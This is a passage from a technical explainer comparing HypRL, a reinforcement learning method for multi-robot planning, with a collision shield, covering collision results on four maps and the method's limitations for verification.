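| ISR | 7.6 | 0.25 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 11.9 | 0.53 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SUNY | 12.5 | 0 | 11.5 | 0 |
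| MIT | 23.2 | 0 | 33.5 | 0 |

HypRL's robots were faster on three of the four maps, but they still collided on two maps. The shield can prevent every collision because a collision is visible in a single joint execution of the two robots, unlike a violation of requirement B.

The shield's zeros in the table are guaranteed if its model of the map is correct, because it blocks every move that would cause a collision. HypRL's zeros were observed in 100 evaluations, ten for each of ten training runs. Even if those evaluations were independent, a failure rate of up to 3% would still be plausible by the Rule of Three. Hsu and colleagues prove that the best policy under their reward is also the best for the formula, but they don't prove that training will find it. Even the best policy may have less than a 100% chance of satisfying the formula.

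HypRL also assumes that the agents can observe the whole environment and share information. Hsu and colleagues currently convert each formula into a score by hand, so a mistake in the conversion would train the agents for a different requirement. A hospital that trained its robot this way would have a plan that tends to keep the diagnosis off the board. To guarantee that the plan always does so, the hospital would still have to verify it after training, for example by self-composition.
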